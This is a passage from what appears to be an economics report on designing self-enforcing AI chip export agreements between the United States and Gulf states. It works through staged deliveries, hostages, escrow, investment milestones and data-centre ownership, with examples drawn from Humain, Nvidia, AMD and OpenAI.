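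Aguiar and Amador (2011) build a model of economic growth in which political parties prefer spending to happen while they hold office, so the prospect of losing power distorts how they weigh the present against the future. In Azzimonti's model, the group in power keeps what it takes from foreign investors, while the whole country suffers from the lower investment that results. Even a dictator sure of staying in power would take too much in this model, and the chance of losing power usually makes this worse. In data on 145 countries from 1984 to 2014, Azzimonti found that foreign investors generally faced higher risks where governments were unstable and societies were divided. This is a correlation, and unstable countries differ from stable ones in many other ways.

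Azzimonti also warns against treating turnover and the discount factor as the same thing. A group that loses power still lives in the same economy, so it cares somewhat about later years. In one special case of the model, turnover made no difference to how much governments took. The 0.81 above is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

Better evidence on elections comes from contracts that governments reopened. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, studied 307 transport and water concessions in five countries, nearly all signed for 20 to 30 years. Governments alone initiated 94 renegotiations, and 79% of them came after the first national election following the signing. That election raised the probability of a government-led renegotiation by a little over ten percentage points. It had no significant effect on renegotiations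 that companies started, which suggests that the cause was politics rather than a shock to the projects. In Limeira, Brazil, a mayor refused a tariff increase that was supposed to be automatic, arguing that the previous administration had signed an unfair contract.

All but one of the 94 cases occurred in Mexico or Brazil, so they may partly reflect two national episodes. Not every renegotiation was hold-up, since a new government can also reopen a contract in ways that benefit both sides. Still, the timing matters for chip agreements because data centres, like toll roads, take longer to pay off than most governments stay in office. Guasch and colleagues found that elections had a milder effect in countries with better bureaucracies. A licensing office whose staff and procedures outlast the minister may likewise soften the effect of elections in an exporting state.

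Gulf monarchs face no such elections, so the host may well be the more patient party. But a patient ruler does not protect a deal whose benefits go to individuals. If an agreement enriches a minister's business partners, the minister has a strong reason to keep it, but a successor inherits the obligations without the income and may win support by cancelling it. When the benefits reach the treasury, the grid operator or a large workforce, the next government also loses by breaking the agreement. In the exporting state, spreading investment across many regions likewise gives more of the next government's supporters a reason to defend the deal.

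### When a breach is hard to see

We have assumed so far that every breach is detected and ends the deal. In practice, an inspector who finds 200 chips missing may not know whether they were smuggled or badly recorded, and a late licence may be a threat or the result of a backlog.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examined this problem in a cartel. Each member sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price could mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. The members can deter cheating by agreeing to compete fiercely for a while whenever the price falls below a certain level. Even when this threat stops all cheating, weak demand sometimes triggers the punishment. The members know that everyone complied, but they still have to carry it out, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices.

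The same logic changes the test. Let d be the chance that a breach ends the deal and f the yearly chance that a false alarm ends it although everyone complied. Leaving hostages aside, the deal holds if

G ≤ δ(d − f)b / (1 − δ(1 − f))

With perfect detection (d = 1 and f = 0), this reduces to the original formula. Suppose the breach gain is again 6, the yearly benefit is 1 and δ = 0.9. An audit that catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 2% of years gives 6.7 on the right-hand side, so the deal holds. A stricter audit that catches every breach but raises a false alarm in 5% of years gives 5.9, so the deal fails. With false alarms that frequent, an honest host has a 40% chance of losing the deal within ten years, so it has less reason to stay honest.

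Suspending deliveries for a fixed time harms honest parties less than ending the deal, but it also deters less. Under the more lenient audit, a breach gain of 6 would require a 20-year suspension, while a gain of 2 would require only three years. Keeping the breach gain small therefore reduces both the damage from mistakes and the temptation to cheat.

False alarms also give an excuse to a party that wants to break its word. In the passage Telser borrows, Machiavelli goes on to tell rulers that princes have never lacked legitimate grounds for an excuse. An ambiguous audit would give an exporting state such grounds.

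### Ranking designs without exact numbers

The main objection to the test is that nobody knows the numbers it requires. No ministry publishes its discount factor, and it would be hard to put a price on keeping a host away from Chinese suppliers. The parties also have reasons to mislead each other. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) studies a party that privately knows its own outside option. If that party sets the terms, it wants its outside option to look worse than it is, because a party without good alternatives seems sure to honour a generous promise, which it can later break. If the other side sets the terms, it wants its outside option to look better, so that it gets a larger share. A host may therefore exaggerate or play down its offers from Huawei, depending on who sets the terms.

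The objection rules out precise predictions, but the test can still rank designs. Money and strategic benefits don't need to be valued separately, because only their ratio matters, meaning the number of years of benefit a breach would be worth. That ratio gives the lowest discount factor at which the deal survives, (G − H)/(G − H + b). A lower figure means the deal can withstand a more impatient government.

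| Design | Breach gain | Yearly benefit | Hostage | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Add a hostage | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Double the yearly benefit | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Halve the breach gain | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Halve the breach gain and add a hostage | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Halving the breach gain while leaving everything else unchanged helps at any discount factor. Whether a larger yearly benefit helps more than a hostage depends on how patient the party is. Raising the yearly benefit by 0.3 adds 2.7 to what a party would forfeit at δ = 0.9, which is more than a hostage of 2 would add, but only 1.2 at δ = 0.8. The hostage is therefore better at binding an impatient government, and the larger benefit is better for a patient one. If nobody knows which kind will be in office, the hostage is the safer choice here, because it makes the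 deal worth keeping down to a discount factor of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the larger benefit.

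## Setting the size and timing of chip deliveries

Delivering half as much at a time is the simplest way to halve what a host gains by breaching the agreement, and this strengthens the deal at any discount factor. A tranche is one instalment of chips or money, which the supplier releases once the other side has met stated conditions. If the host breaches after receiving a tranche, the exporting state loses that tranche but can withhold the rest without going to court. This works only as long as the host expects another tranche.

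In the examples below, the host gives something in return after each delivery. This could be money, a promised investment or a period of compliance with security rules.

### Why a known last tranche fails

Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver chips in four tranches. Each costs the supplier 25 and is worth 35 to the buyer, who owes 25 after delivery. The buyer gains 10 on each tranche it pays for, and if it fails to pay, the supplier stops delivering.

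| Buyer stops paying at | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|
| First tranche | 35 |
| Second tranche | 45 |
| Third tranche | 55 |
| Fourth tranche | 65 |
| Never | 40 |

The buyer earns more by defaulting on the second payment than by making every payment, and it earns the most by waiting to default on the fourth. The supplier can foresee this, so it won't ship the fourth tranche. As with any known end date, the same reasoning then rules out each earlier tranche, back to the first, so a trade worth 40 never starts.

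Asking the buyer to pay in advance only reverses the problem, since the supplier could keep the last payment and ship nothing.

### Leaving the end open

Suppose instead that after every tranche there is a probability q that another will follow. The test from the previous section still applies, with q in place of the discount factor. A buyer that has just received a tranche could save 25 by not paying, but it would lose a gain of 10 on each later one. It therefore pays if

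25 ≤ 10q/(1 − q)

which means that q must be at least 25/35, or about 0.71. The figure for q has to allow for anything that might stop the next delivery even though the buyer has behaved well, such as an election or a war, and for the buyer's impatience.

If deliveries are annual and q is 0.6, later tranches are worth 15 to the buyer, less than the 25 it could save by defaulting, so the deal fails. If each tranche is half the size and arrives every six months, the buyer can save only 12.5 by defaulting. A relationship with a 0.6 chance of lasting a year has about a 0.77 chance of lasting six months (the square root of 0.6), so later tranches are worth about 17 to the buyer, and it pays. The planned number of chips per year is the same, and the politics are no more stable.

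The threshold of 0.71 applies to the gap between one delivery and the next, whatever the size of the tranche. With these costs and values, the longest workable gap depends on how stable the relationship is.

| Chance that the relationship lasts another year | Longest gap between deliveries |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 38 months |
| 0.8 | About 18 months |
| 0.6 | About 8 months |
| 0.3 | About 3 months |

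The price also matters, because a supplier that takes more of the gain leaves the buyer with less reason to protect the relationship. If the supplier charged 30 instead of 25, the buyer would pay only if q were at least 30/35, or about 0.86.

### Gradual investment without a contract

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, consider an extreme case of hold-up. A seller invests for a buyer who gets all the benefit, and no court can verify the investment or order payment. If the seller has to invest everything before the buyer pays, it invests nothing. But if it can invest a little, wait for repayment and then invest a little more, the seller can keep investing and the buyer can keep paying, as long as neither knows which instalment will be the last.

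In their model, outside events may end the relationship after any instalment. A higher risk of this reduces investment, and as the risk approaches zero, the result approaches the efficient one. The arrangement works because it has no fixed end date, not because it might end early. A treaty could meet this condition if it renewed automatically unless a party objected.

The instalments have to shrink because, beyond a certain size, more investment in the project isn't worth its cost. As the seller nears that size, the buyer has less left to lose by defaulting, so the seller can trust it with only a smaller instalment. Pitchford and Snyder work through an example in which the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each instalment. If the efficient total is 100, their formula gives instalments of about 20, 11, 8, 5, 4 and so on. The parties would have 70% of the possible gain even if the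 relationship ended after the first instalment, and on average they get 90%. Under the best schedule, the buyer pays the seller exactly what it spent, which leaves the buyer with all the future gain and therefore the most to lose by defaulting.

Pitchford and Snyder contrast this with an earlier model of venture capital, in which later instalments eventually grow. In that model, the investor builds up collateral, which improves its bargaining position. An exporting state cannot easily repossess chips in a foreign data centre, so the chips it has already shipped give it no such protection.

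Cooperation can survive even when both sides know when it will end. Pitchford and Snyder cite experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money, which ends the game, or to pass. In theory, the first player takes the money at once, but real players usually let the pot grow for several rounds. A chip agreement with a fixed final delivery might likewise survive for a while, though it would be weakest near the end, when the host holds the most chips.

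Splitting a project into steps doesn't always help. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) study two partners who take turns contributing to a project until it is complete. Neither partner can recover its contributions, and an unfinished project earns nothing. Because each would like the other to cover the remaining cost, they may never finish a project that would have benefited them both.

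If each tranche of chips goes into a hall with its own power and cooling, the host keeps working capacity whenever deliveries stop. If no chip can run until the host finishes a large substation and the whole site, it could end up with an expensive site it cannot use. Admati and Perry find that the outcome is efficient when partners only pledge their contributions and pay once the pledges cover the full cost. A host could do the same for the parts it cannot divide, starting the substation only when it has enough licences and signed tenants to justify it.

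### What staging leaves exposed

Staging deliveries protects the latest tranche but does little about the chips that arrived earlier. A host that has received chips for five years could rent them to a Chinese company or use them for military purposes that the agreement forbids, and the exporting state could withhold only the next tranche.

In the earlier example of half-yearly deliveries, the future of the agreement is worth about 17.2 to the host. If misuse would bring the host 1 for every working tranche, and a host that misuses its chips also stops paying, it would gain 16.5 by breaking the agreement after four tranches, so it complies, but 17.5 after five, so it doesn't. If the chips last five years, the stock levels off at ten tranches and the gain from a breach at 22.5.

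Quarterly deliveries would save this deal. The unpaid bill falls to 6.25 and misuse of the full five-year stock is still worth 10, for a total of 16.25, which is less than the deal's future value of about 18.3. But if misuse were worth twice as much, no delivery schedule would be enough. Misusing the full stock would then be worth 20 to the host, while the deal's future value would be only 19.6 even with a continuous stream of tiny deliveries.

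Smaller tranches therefore give good protection against a host that might skip its payments or investments. They give little protection if the host mainly wants to use the chips for a forbidden purpose, and none against misuse that the exporting state never discovers.

### How long the host stays dependent

Because chips age and need replacing, it is easier to avoid a fixed last delivery. A campus that needed chips only once would resemble Pitchford and Snyder's project, with less still to come after each delivery. If chips last about five years, a host that fills its campus over five years will need a fifth of the total every year for as long as it runs the site. A host that fills the same campus in two years needs no new chips for the next three, so during that time the exporting state has little to withhold. Spreading deliveries over roughly the life of the chips is safer, though the host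 waits longer for a full campus.

New generations of chips can make a host want replacements sooner. Nvidia's Vera Rubin had the fastest sales growth of any product in the company's history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. A host that rents computing power to AI developers is under more pressure to upgrade than one that uses its chips for public services, because it has to compete with sites that already have the newer chips. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce runs fraud detection and business registration on Blackwell chips, as Middle East AI News reported, and could probably keep doing so for years after a cutoff.

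A second supplier makes a host less dependent on Nvidia, but not necessarily on the US government. The Saudi company Humain has a $10 billion deal with the American chipmaker AMD, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. The first AMD systems were running by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). But the United States also controls exports of AMD's best chips. Only a supplier outside American control would weaken the threat to withhold the next tranche. The threat is already weaker if a host expects to have such a supplier in three years.

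### Humain's deliveries

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and develop AI. That month NVIDIA (2025) announced a plan for up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 Blackwell chips. Humain expected to begin buying within 30 days for a 50-megawatt site that would open in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. RCR Wireless later reported that Humain's first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each.

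Humain expanded its plans before the chips arrived, announcing on 19 November 2025 that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years (HUMAIN, 2025). The total covers sites in both the United States and Saudi Arabia, so some of the GPUs need no export licence. Hours later, the US government authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of the announced total, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute called the approval modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips it estimated a gigawatt would need.

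A small first approval with more to follow is close to what the theory recommends. The United States risked little, and Humain had good reason to behave well.

According to Sharikat Mubasher, by September 2026 Humain had 1.1 megawatts of its Nvidia cloud service in operation and planned to reach 35.1 megawatts by 2027. Customers were already using over 90% of the operating capacity. At the ratio of GPUs to power in Humain's next phase, 1.1 megawatts is enough for fewer than 500 GPUs.

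The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain announced a programme of about 27,000 GPUs and 84 megawatts. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists the phases. The table divides the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips in proportion to capacity.

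| Chips | Approximate number | Megawatts | Customer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 6,000 | 14 | Not announced | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Vera Rubin | 15,000 | 50 | Unnamed American customer | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin | 6,000 | 20 | Humain's own cloud | July or August 2027 |

EconoTimes notes that Humain did not say whether these 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets. Some of them appear to, because the existing 1.1 megawatts, the 14 in the first phase and the 20 for Humain's cloud add up to exactly the 35.1 megawatts it planned in September. If so, only the American customer's 50 megawatts are additional to that plan. The whole programme is less than 5% of the 600,000 GPUs.

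The programme may also need further approvals. Hancock (2026) notes in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements, and that Saudi Arabia lacks the export status that lets approved companies in the UAE buy without a licence. The 2025 ceiling counts chips in GB300 equivalents. Bernstein's figures for whole racks imply that a Vera Rubin chip is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB300. At that ratio, if equivalence is measured by computing speed, Humain's own share of the programme would count as about 27,000 chips and fit under the ceiling. The American customer's share would count as more than 50,000 and exceed it, although that customer might get its own licence.

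Humain's tranches are growing, whereas those in Pitchford and Snyder's model shrink. Growing tranches are sound as long as much larger deliveries lie ahead, and Humain is aiming for gigawatts. But a host is restrained by the number of chips it expects, which may be far below the number in a press release. That expectation can change for reasons unrelated to the host's conduct. When Nvidia's leadership crisis broke in November 2026, Hancock reported that American lawmakers were using it to press for new chip controls, and that Gulf governments feared slower approvals. If the next tranche becomes less likely, there is less reason to honour the present one, even if both sides have kept every promise.

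The delay does not prove hold-up. Humain was a new company that had to raise money and find customers during a war in the region, and it insisted in September that it was on schedule. The programme does not test the theory either, because its phases seem to follow Nvidia's product releases and site readiness more than any record of good behaviour.

### What staging costs

The most visible cost is idle capacity. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for GPUs, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve up to a gigawatt. The grid connections could therefore serve up to 40 times the capacity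 that the chip loan would fill. Nexithon Technologies warns that the state will carry idle capacity if tenants arrive late, and late licences would have the same effect.

Building a hall before its chips arrive creates exposure, but it is much cheaper than holding chips until a hall is ready. Humain has tendered a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh for an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). At 6% interest, each year that the finished building stood empty would cost $60 million. The racks to fill it would cost about $3.2 billion on Bernstein's June estimate, and would lose over $500 million in value for each year they sat unused without a building.

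The host can limit its exposure by staging its spending. The Riyadh tender includes an option to expand to 200 megawatts, so Humain can commit to half the site and decide on the rest later. The state fund's rules also require tenants to have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or to be close to doing so, before the financing closes. Grid connections are harder to divide, so a host may have to accept some exposure on them.

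Delay can also reduce the value of the host's chips. The Middle East Institute notes that an advanced chip remains among the best available only briefly, and it has urged Washington to set a standard period between approval and delivery. Counting in GB300 equivalents helps because a buyer whose approval comes late could order a newer model instead, although it would get fewer chips.

Each delivery also needs its own inspections and paperwork, so tranches cannot be too small. Pitchford and Snyder assume that the buyer can check and repay each instalment at no cost. They warn that a fixed cost would make their arrangement unravel, because the gains from the late, small instalments would no longer cover it. Equal tranches can survive a fixed cost if they are large enough. Suppose that each delivery in the earlier example costs the host 1. Half-yearly tranches still hold, because future deliveries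 are worth 13.7 to the host and reneging would save it only 12.5. Quarterly tranches hold by a wider margin. Monthly tranches fail, because each would bring the host a gain of only 0.83, which is less than the cost of the checks.

Finally, every tranche gives the exporting state another chance to ask for more. In *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams*, Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang (2013) study a manager who can commit to a project's requirements only when it is nearly finished, and who therefore has an incentive to extend them as the work progresses. Officials can do the same with security rules, because they can always name a further safeguard and some of their requests will be justified. The exporting state could reduce the problem by fixing the conditions for each tranche before the host starts building the data hall for it. The host could then refuse new terms before spending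 its money on the hall.

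## Tying investment and ownership to deliveries

In most chip agreements, the host pays partly by investing in the exporting state, as in the UAE's dollar-for-dollar matching. This investment can also serve as a hostage, because the host stands to lose it by breaking the deal. Whether it makes the agreement more stable depends on who could seize the assets and how closely the spending tracks chip deliveries.

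### What makes a good hostage

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how businesses use hostages to support exchanges that depend on specialised investment. A good hostage is very valuable to the giver. The usual advice is that it should also be worth little to the taker, who might otherwise look for an excuse to keep it. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the plainer one, because the enemy will be less inclined to keep her. Parisi (2017) distinguishes a hostage from collateral, which both sides value about equally.

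Hostages can fail in other ways. King Stephen of England took the rebel baron John Marshal's son hostage to guarantee an agreement over a besieged castle. John prepared for another siege anyway. When the king threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Friedman observes in *The Hostage Problem* that the king had overestimated what the hostage was worth to the giver. Stephen also couldn't bring himself to kill the child, so the threat might have failed even against a devoted father.

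A hostage that is useless to the taker also has a drawback, which a model from Williamson's 1985 book illustrates. A producer has to buy special equipment before its customer knows whether it will want the product. Suppose the equipment costs 12 and the product then costs 20 to make. The customer later learns what the product is worth to it, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and can cancel the order. Competition holds the producer's average profit to zero.

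| Arrangement | Price | Order goes ahead | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostage | 40 | 60% of the time | 18 |
| Hostage worth 12 to both sides | 32 | 80% | 20 |
| Hostage worth 12 to the customer, nothing to the producer | About 36 | 76% | About 17 |

Without a hostage, the producer has to recover its equipment cost from the orders that go ahead. It therefore charges 40, and the customer cancels whenever the product is worth between 20 and 40, even though it would have been worth making. If the producer keeps a hostage worth 12 after each cancellation, it recovers its equipment cost of 12 whether or not the customer cancels, so it can charge less. But if the hostage is useless to the producer, each cancellation destroys something valuable, and the customer does worse than with no hostage.

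A hostage that is useless to the taker therefore suits a giver who only needs to prove that it is serious and expects never to lose what it has pledged. Where honest parties will sometimes have to cancel, the hostage should compensate the other side, but this gives the taker a reason to contrive a breach or exaggerate what it spent on equipment. Williamson's remedy is for each side to invest in specialised assets that would lose value if the other left. Because neither side hands anything over, there is nothing to seize. He interprets exchanges between oil companies this way, such as one in Canada in which Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces and received Shell's products in Montreal.

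### Investment in the exporting state

Owning assets in the United States gives a host state a reason to keep its agreement. A Gulf fund that owns a data centre in Texas cannot move it, and could lose the income from it if the fund's government let restricted chips reach China. Treasury bonds are a weaker incentive, because the host could sell them before breaking the agreement.

However, the exporting state can freeze these assets. The United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in 1979, and in 2022 it and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Political opposition alone can force a sale. In 2006 the Dubai company DP World agreed to sell its newly acquired American port operations after Congress objected, even though the Bush administration had approved the purchase. A data centre would keep serving American customers after the government froze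 its owner's profits, so it would still have considerable value to the United States.

In the earlier numerical example, the host had 13.5 to lose and 8 to gain by breaking the deal, while the exporting state had only 4 to lose and 6 to gain. Suppose the host places assets worth 3 in the exporting state, which could capture 2 of that by freezing them. The host would then have 16.5 to lose, although it already had enough reason to comply. The exporting state, which did need a stronger reason to comply, would instead have 8 to gain by breaking the deal, up from 6.

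Investment that the host has not yet made discourages the exporting state from breaking the deal, because the exporting state would lose that investment. A host should therefore spend gradually, as the chips arrive, and limit how much the exporting state could seize at any one time. For instance, it could lend money for several short construction projects, one after another, instead of buying one large campus outright.

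### Why investment starts small

Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994) models a company that invests abroad year after year. The foreign government could seize the company's assets there, but would then attract no more investment. Under the best self-enforcing contract, the company invests too little at first and more later, and the government receives little or nothing until investment nears its peak.

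Delaying payments to the government allows investment to grow. Suppose the government has a discount factor of 0.8 and expects 10 a year from year 5 onwards. At the start of year 5, those payments are worth 50 to it. A year earlier they are worth 40, and a year before that 32. The company can safely put at risk up to the amount the government would forfeit.

| Year | Safe exposure if the government receives 10 a year from year 5 | Safe exposure if it receives 4.1 a year from year 1 |
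|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 20 |
| 3 | 32 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 onwards | 50 | 20 |

Both payment plans are worth the same to the government at the start, but the one with later payments eventually protects two and a half times as much investment.

As the government's returns rise, the company's expected future returns fall. Thomas and Worrall connect this to the "obsolescing bargain", the economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 observation that a host government gains bargaining power once a foreign company has built its mine or factory. In their model, the parties plan for this shift from the beginning.

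The model fits data centres better than mines. A data centre needs new equipment every few years, so its host always has some future investment to lose. The model applies both to an American cloud firm investing in the Gulf and to a Gulf fund investing in Ohio, and each should start small. But payments scheduled late in the agreement work badly with a government that expects to leave office soon.

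Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, gives a different reason for investment to grow. An entrepreneur whose skills are essential to a new venture can wait until an investor has put in all the money, then demand a larger share. If the investor pays in rounds, the early rounds build assets it can claim as collateral, which makes larger rounds safe later. A Gulf fund financing an American power plant could protect itself by taking title to the land and turbines before paying for the rest. As with tranches of chips, each round also gives the payer a chance to demand better terms.

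### Arranging the exchange

The party that performs second in each round is tempted to keep what it has received and stop, so that party should be the one with more to lose by ending the deal. In the numerical example, the host has more to lose, which suggests that the exporting state should ship each batch before the host makes the matching investment. An exporting state may refuse because it cannot get the chips back. The host can then go first with spending it could largely recover, such as land or turbines, and leave the specialised work until the chips arrive.

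The two sides also have to agree on what counts as performance.

| Milestone | How a party could meet it without delivering much |
|---|---|
| Money pledged | Relabel investments it had already planned, or quietly drop the pledge |
| Money spent | Overpay an affiliate, or buy existing shares that add no capacity |
| Capacity built | Finish an empty shell without enough power or cooling |

Working capacity is the hardest of these to fake, especially if it is measured by the electricity the computers draw. But if the exporting state does nothing until a site is finished, the host has no assurance of chips when it is most exposed. The exporting state could instead issue the licence once the host has spent an agreed share of the cost, and allow shipment once the hall has power.

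If the exporting state certifies the milestone, it can contrive a failure, but it has little reason to believe a certification by the host. Lenders on large construction projects often rely on an independent engineer to certify progress before they release money. An engineer can count racks and read meters but cannot settle whether security is adequate. It is therefore better to release investment according to megawatts and audit security separately, so that a security dispute does not stop every payment.

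Escrow can make an exchange almost simultaneous, because a third party holds the payment and releases it once the other side has performed. The United States and Iran ended the embassy hostage crisis this way in January 1981. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an escrow account at the Bank of England, where the money became available for release once Algeria certified that the 52 American captives had left Iran. This arrangement required both governments to trust Algeria and the bank instead of each other.

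In a chip agreement, escrow would remove the host's temptation to take a delivery without paying. In the earlier example of half-yearly tranches, a breach was worth 22.5 to the host, 12.5 from the unpaid bill and 10 from misusing ten tranches, which was more than the 17.2 it would forfeit. With the payment in escrow, the host would gain only the 10 from misuse, so the deal holds. The cost is modest, at about $48 million to hold the $3.2 billion price of racks for a 100-megawatt site for three months at 6% interest.

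Escrow cannot protect an export licence, because the exporting state could withdraw the licence the next day. It also cannot govern how the host uses the chips over the following five years, unless the agent holds back part of a deposit for that long. The account should be outside both governments' reach, which is difficult to arrange for large sums in dollars.

### What Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI agreed

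In September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The plan resembled the staged exchange that the theory recommends, but it was only a letter of intent. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the companies still had no definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later Huang called the $100 billion "never a commitment", as Fortune (2026) reported. The companies then replaced the plan with a $30 billion equity investment, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). Because no payments ever fell due, the episode reveals little about how payments per gigawatt would have worked, but it does show the risk of treating a pledge as a milestone.

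In August 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to use its credit to support the developer SB Energy in building a campus in Ohio that will use only Nvidia hardware (NVIDIA, 2026). SB Energy will lease the campus to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders relied on Nvidia's, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, but its shares fell 5% when this became public. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that it settled on a maximum of $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres become ready for service, and Kress expects the first phase to begin in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, according to Jon Peddie Research.

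Nvidia's guarantee exposes it to a real risk. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, when it had expected nearly 20% more, and that it had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. A host state could ask a chipmaker for a similar guarantee before building for an American tenant. The state would want the guarantee to cover a halt in export licences as well as a default, but a chipmaker may be reluctant to insure against its own government's decisions.

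According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company gave its customer OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in tranches, the first of which depends on the delivery of one gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips. To earn them all, OpenAI and its partners must buy six gigawatts, and AMD's share price must reach $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion. Only the first gigawatt is a binding order. If AMD ends the supply agreement for cause, OpenAI loses any shares it has not yet earned.

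These unearned shares give OpenAI a reason to keep buying from AMD, but only until it earns the last tranche or the warrant expires in October 2030. AMD also benefits if shares go unearned, so it has some incentive to look for grounds to end the agreement. An American court could decide whether those grounds were genuine, but a host state would have much weaker protection against an exporting state that held an asset the host had pledged as security.

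The share-price condition is harder to defend, because OpenAI could buy everything it promised and still lose part of the reward if the stock market falls. AMD's shares rose above $600 in 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. They closed at $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). They fell another 8% on 4 December, the day after the news of OpenAI's disappointing sales. Such a reward shrinks when demand for AI weakens, which is when a customer is most tempted to cancel.

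Deliveries had begun by November 2026, when AMD reported a charge of $1.1 billion for this warrant and a similar one for Meta, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). Colliander (2026) calculates in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that the two customers could together own about a sixth of AMD if they earn all their shares. AMD took the opposite approach with Anthropic. It agreed in July to supply two gigawatts of chips and to invest up to $5 billion in its customer, according to James's (2026) *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*.

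The wording of the milestones varies. AMD's filing refers to delivery of the first gigawatt, while OpenAI described the milestone as deployment. Meta's first tranche depends on shipment, according to the terms quoted by Boardroom Alpha. Months can pass between these events if a data hall is not ready, so an agreement between states should specify which one counts.

States could adapt the warrant to restrain the exporting state, the party that most needs restraint. The host's data-centre company could give that state a right to buy shares, earned as licensed chips entered service. Withholding licences would then reduce the value of the exporting state's own holding. Such an arrangement is plausible, since the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025. But a loss to the Treasury may matter little to the officials who decide on licences.

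### Who should own the data centre

Under Grossman and Hart's theory, ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most and is hardest to specify in a contract. That party has the most to lose in later bargaining, and ownership protects it because an owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the theory to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning to provide a service aboard a yacht, and a tycoon would value that service at 240. If the chef or the tycoon owns the yacht, they split the 240 equally, and the chef's 120 covers the cost of learning. If the skipper owns it, all three share the 240 equally, even though anyone could do the skipper's job. The chef would then receive only 80, so the chef never learns. Giving ownership of a data centre to a well-connected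 local company that contributes little could discourage investment in the same way.

A contract can protect the party that supplies money or gigawatts without making it the owner. Ownership matters more for work that is hard to specify in a contract, such as the operator's care in guarding chips and screening customers, or the host's effort to keep the power reliable and the permits prompt. Suppose that investing i creates value of 40√i if it goes into the operator's work and 20√i if it goes into the host's. A sole owner can realise half the value of its own work without the other party. In a joint venture where each partner can block the other, neither can realise anything alone. The parties split the remaining value equally.

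| Owner | Surplus from the operator's work | Surplus from the host's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud firm, which operates the site | 375 | 75 | 450 |
| Host-owned company, which hires the operator | 300 | 94 | 394 |
| Joint venture | 300 | 75 | 375 |

With perfect contracts, the total would be 500. The cloud firm is the best owner here because its work matters more. If local power and permits mattered more, the host's company would be the best owner. A host-owned company could also run the site itself, though it may take years to learn how. This would give the people guarding the chips the protection of ownership.

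The joint venture does worst in this example because each partner has a veto. But Maija Halonen showed in 2002 that joint ownership can support cooperation in a lasting relationship because it leaves both partners so badly off after a breakdown.

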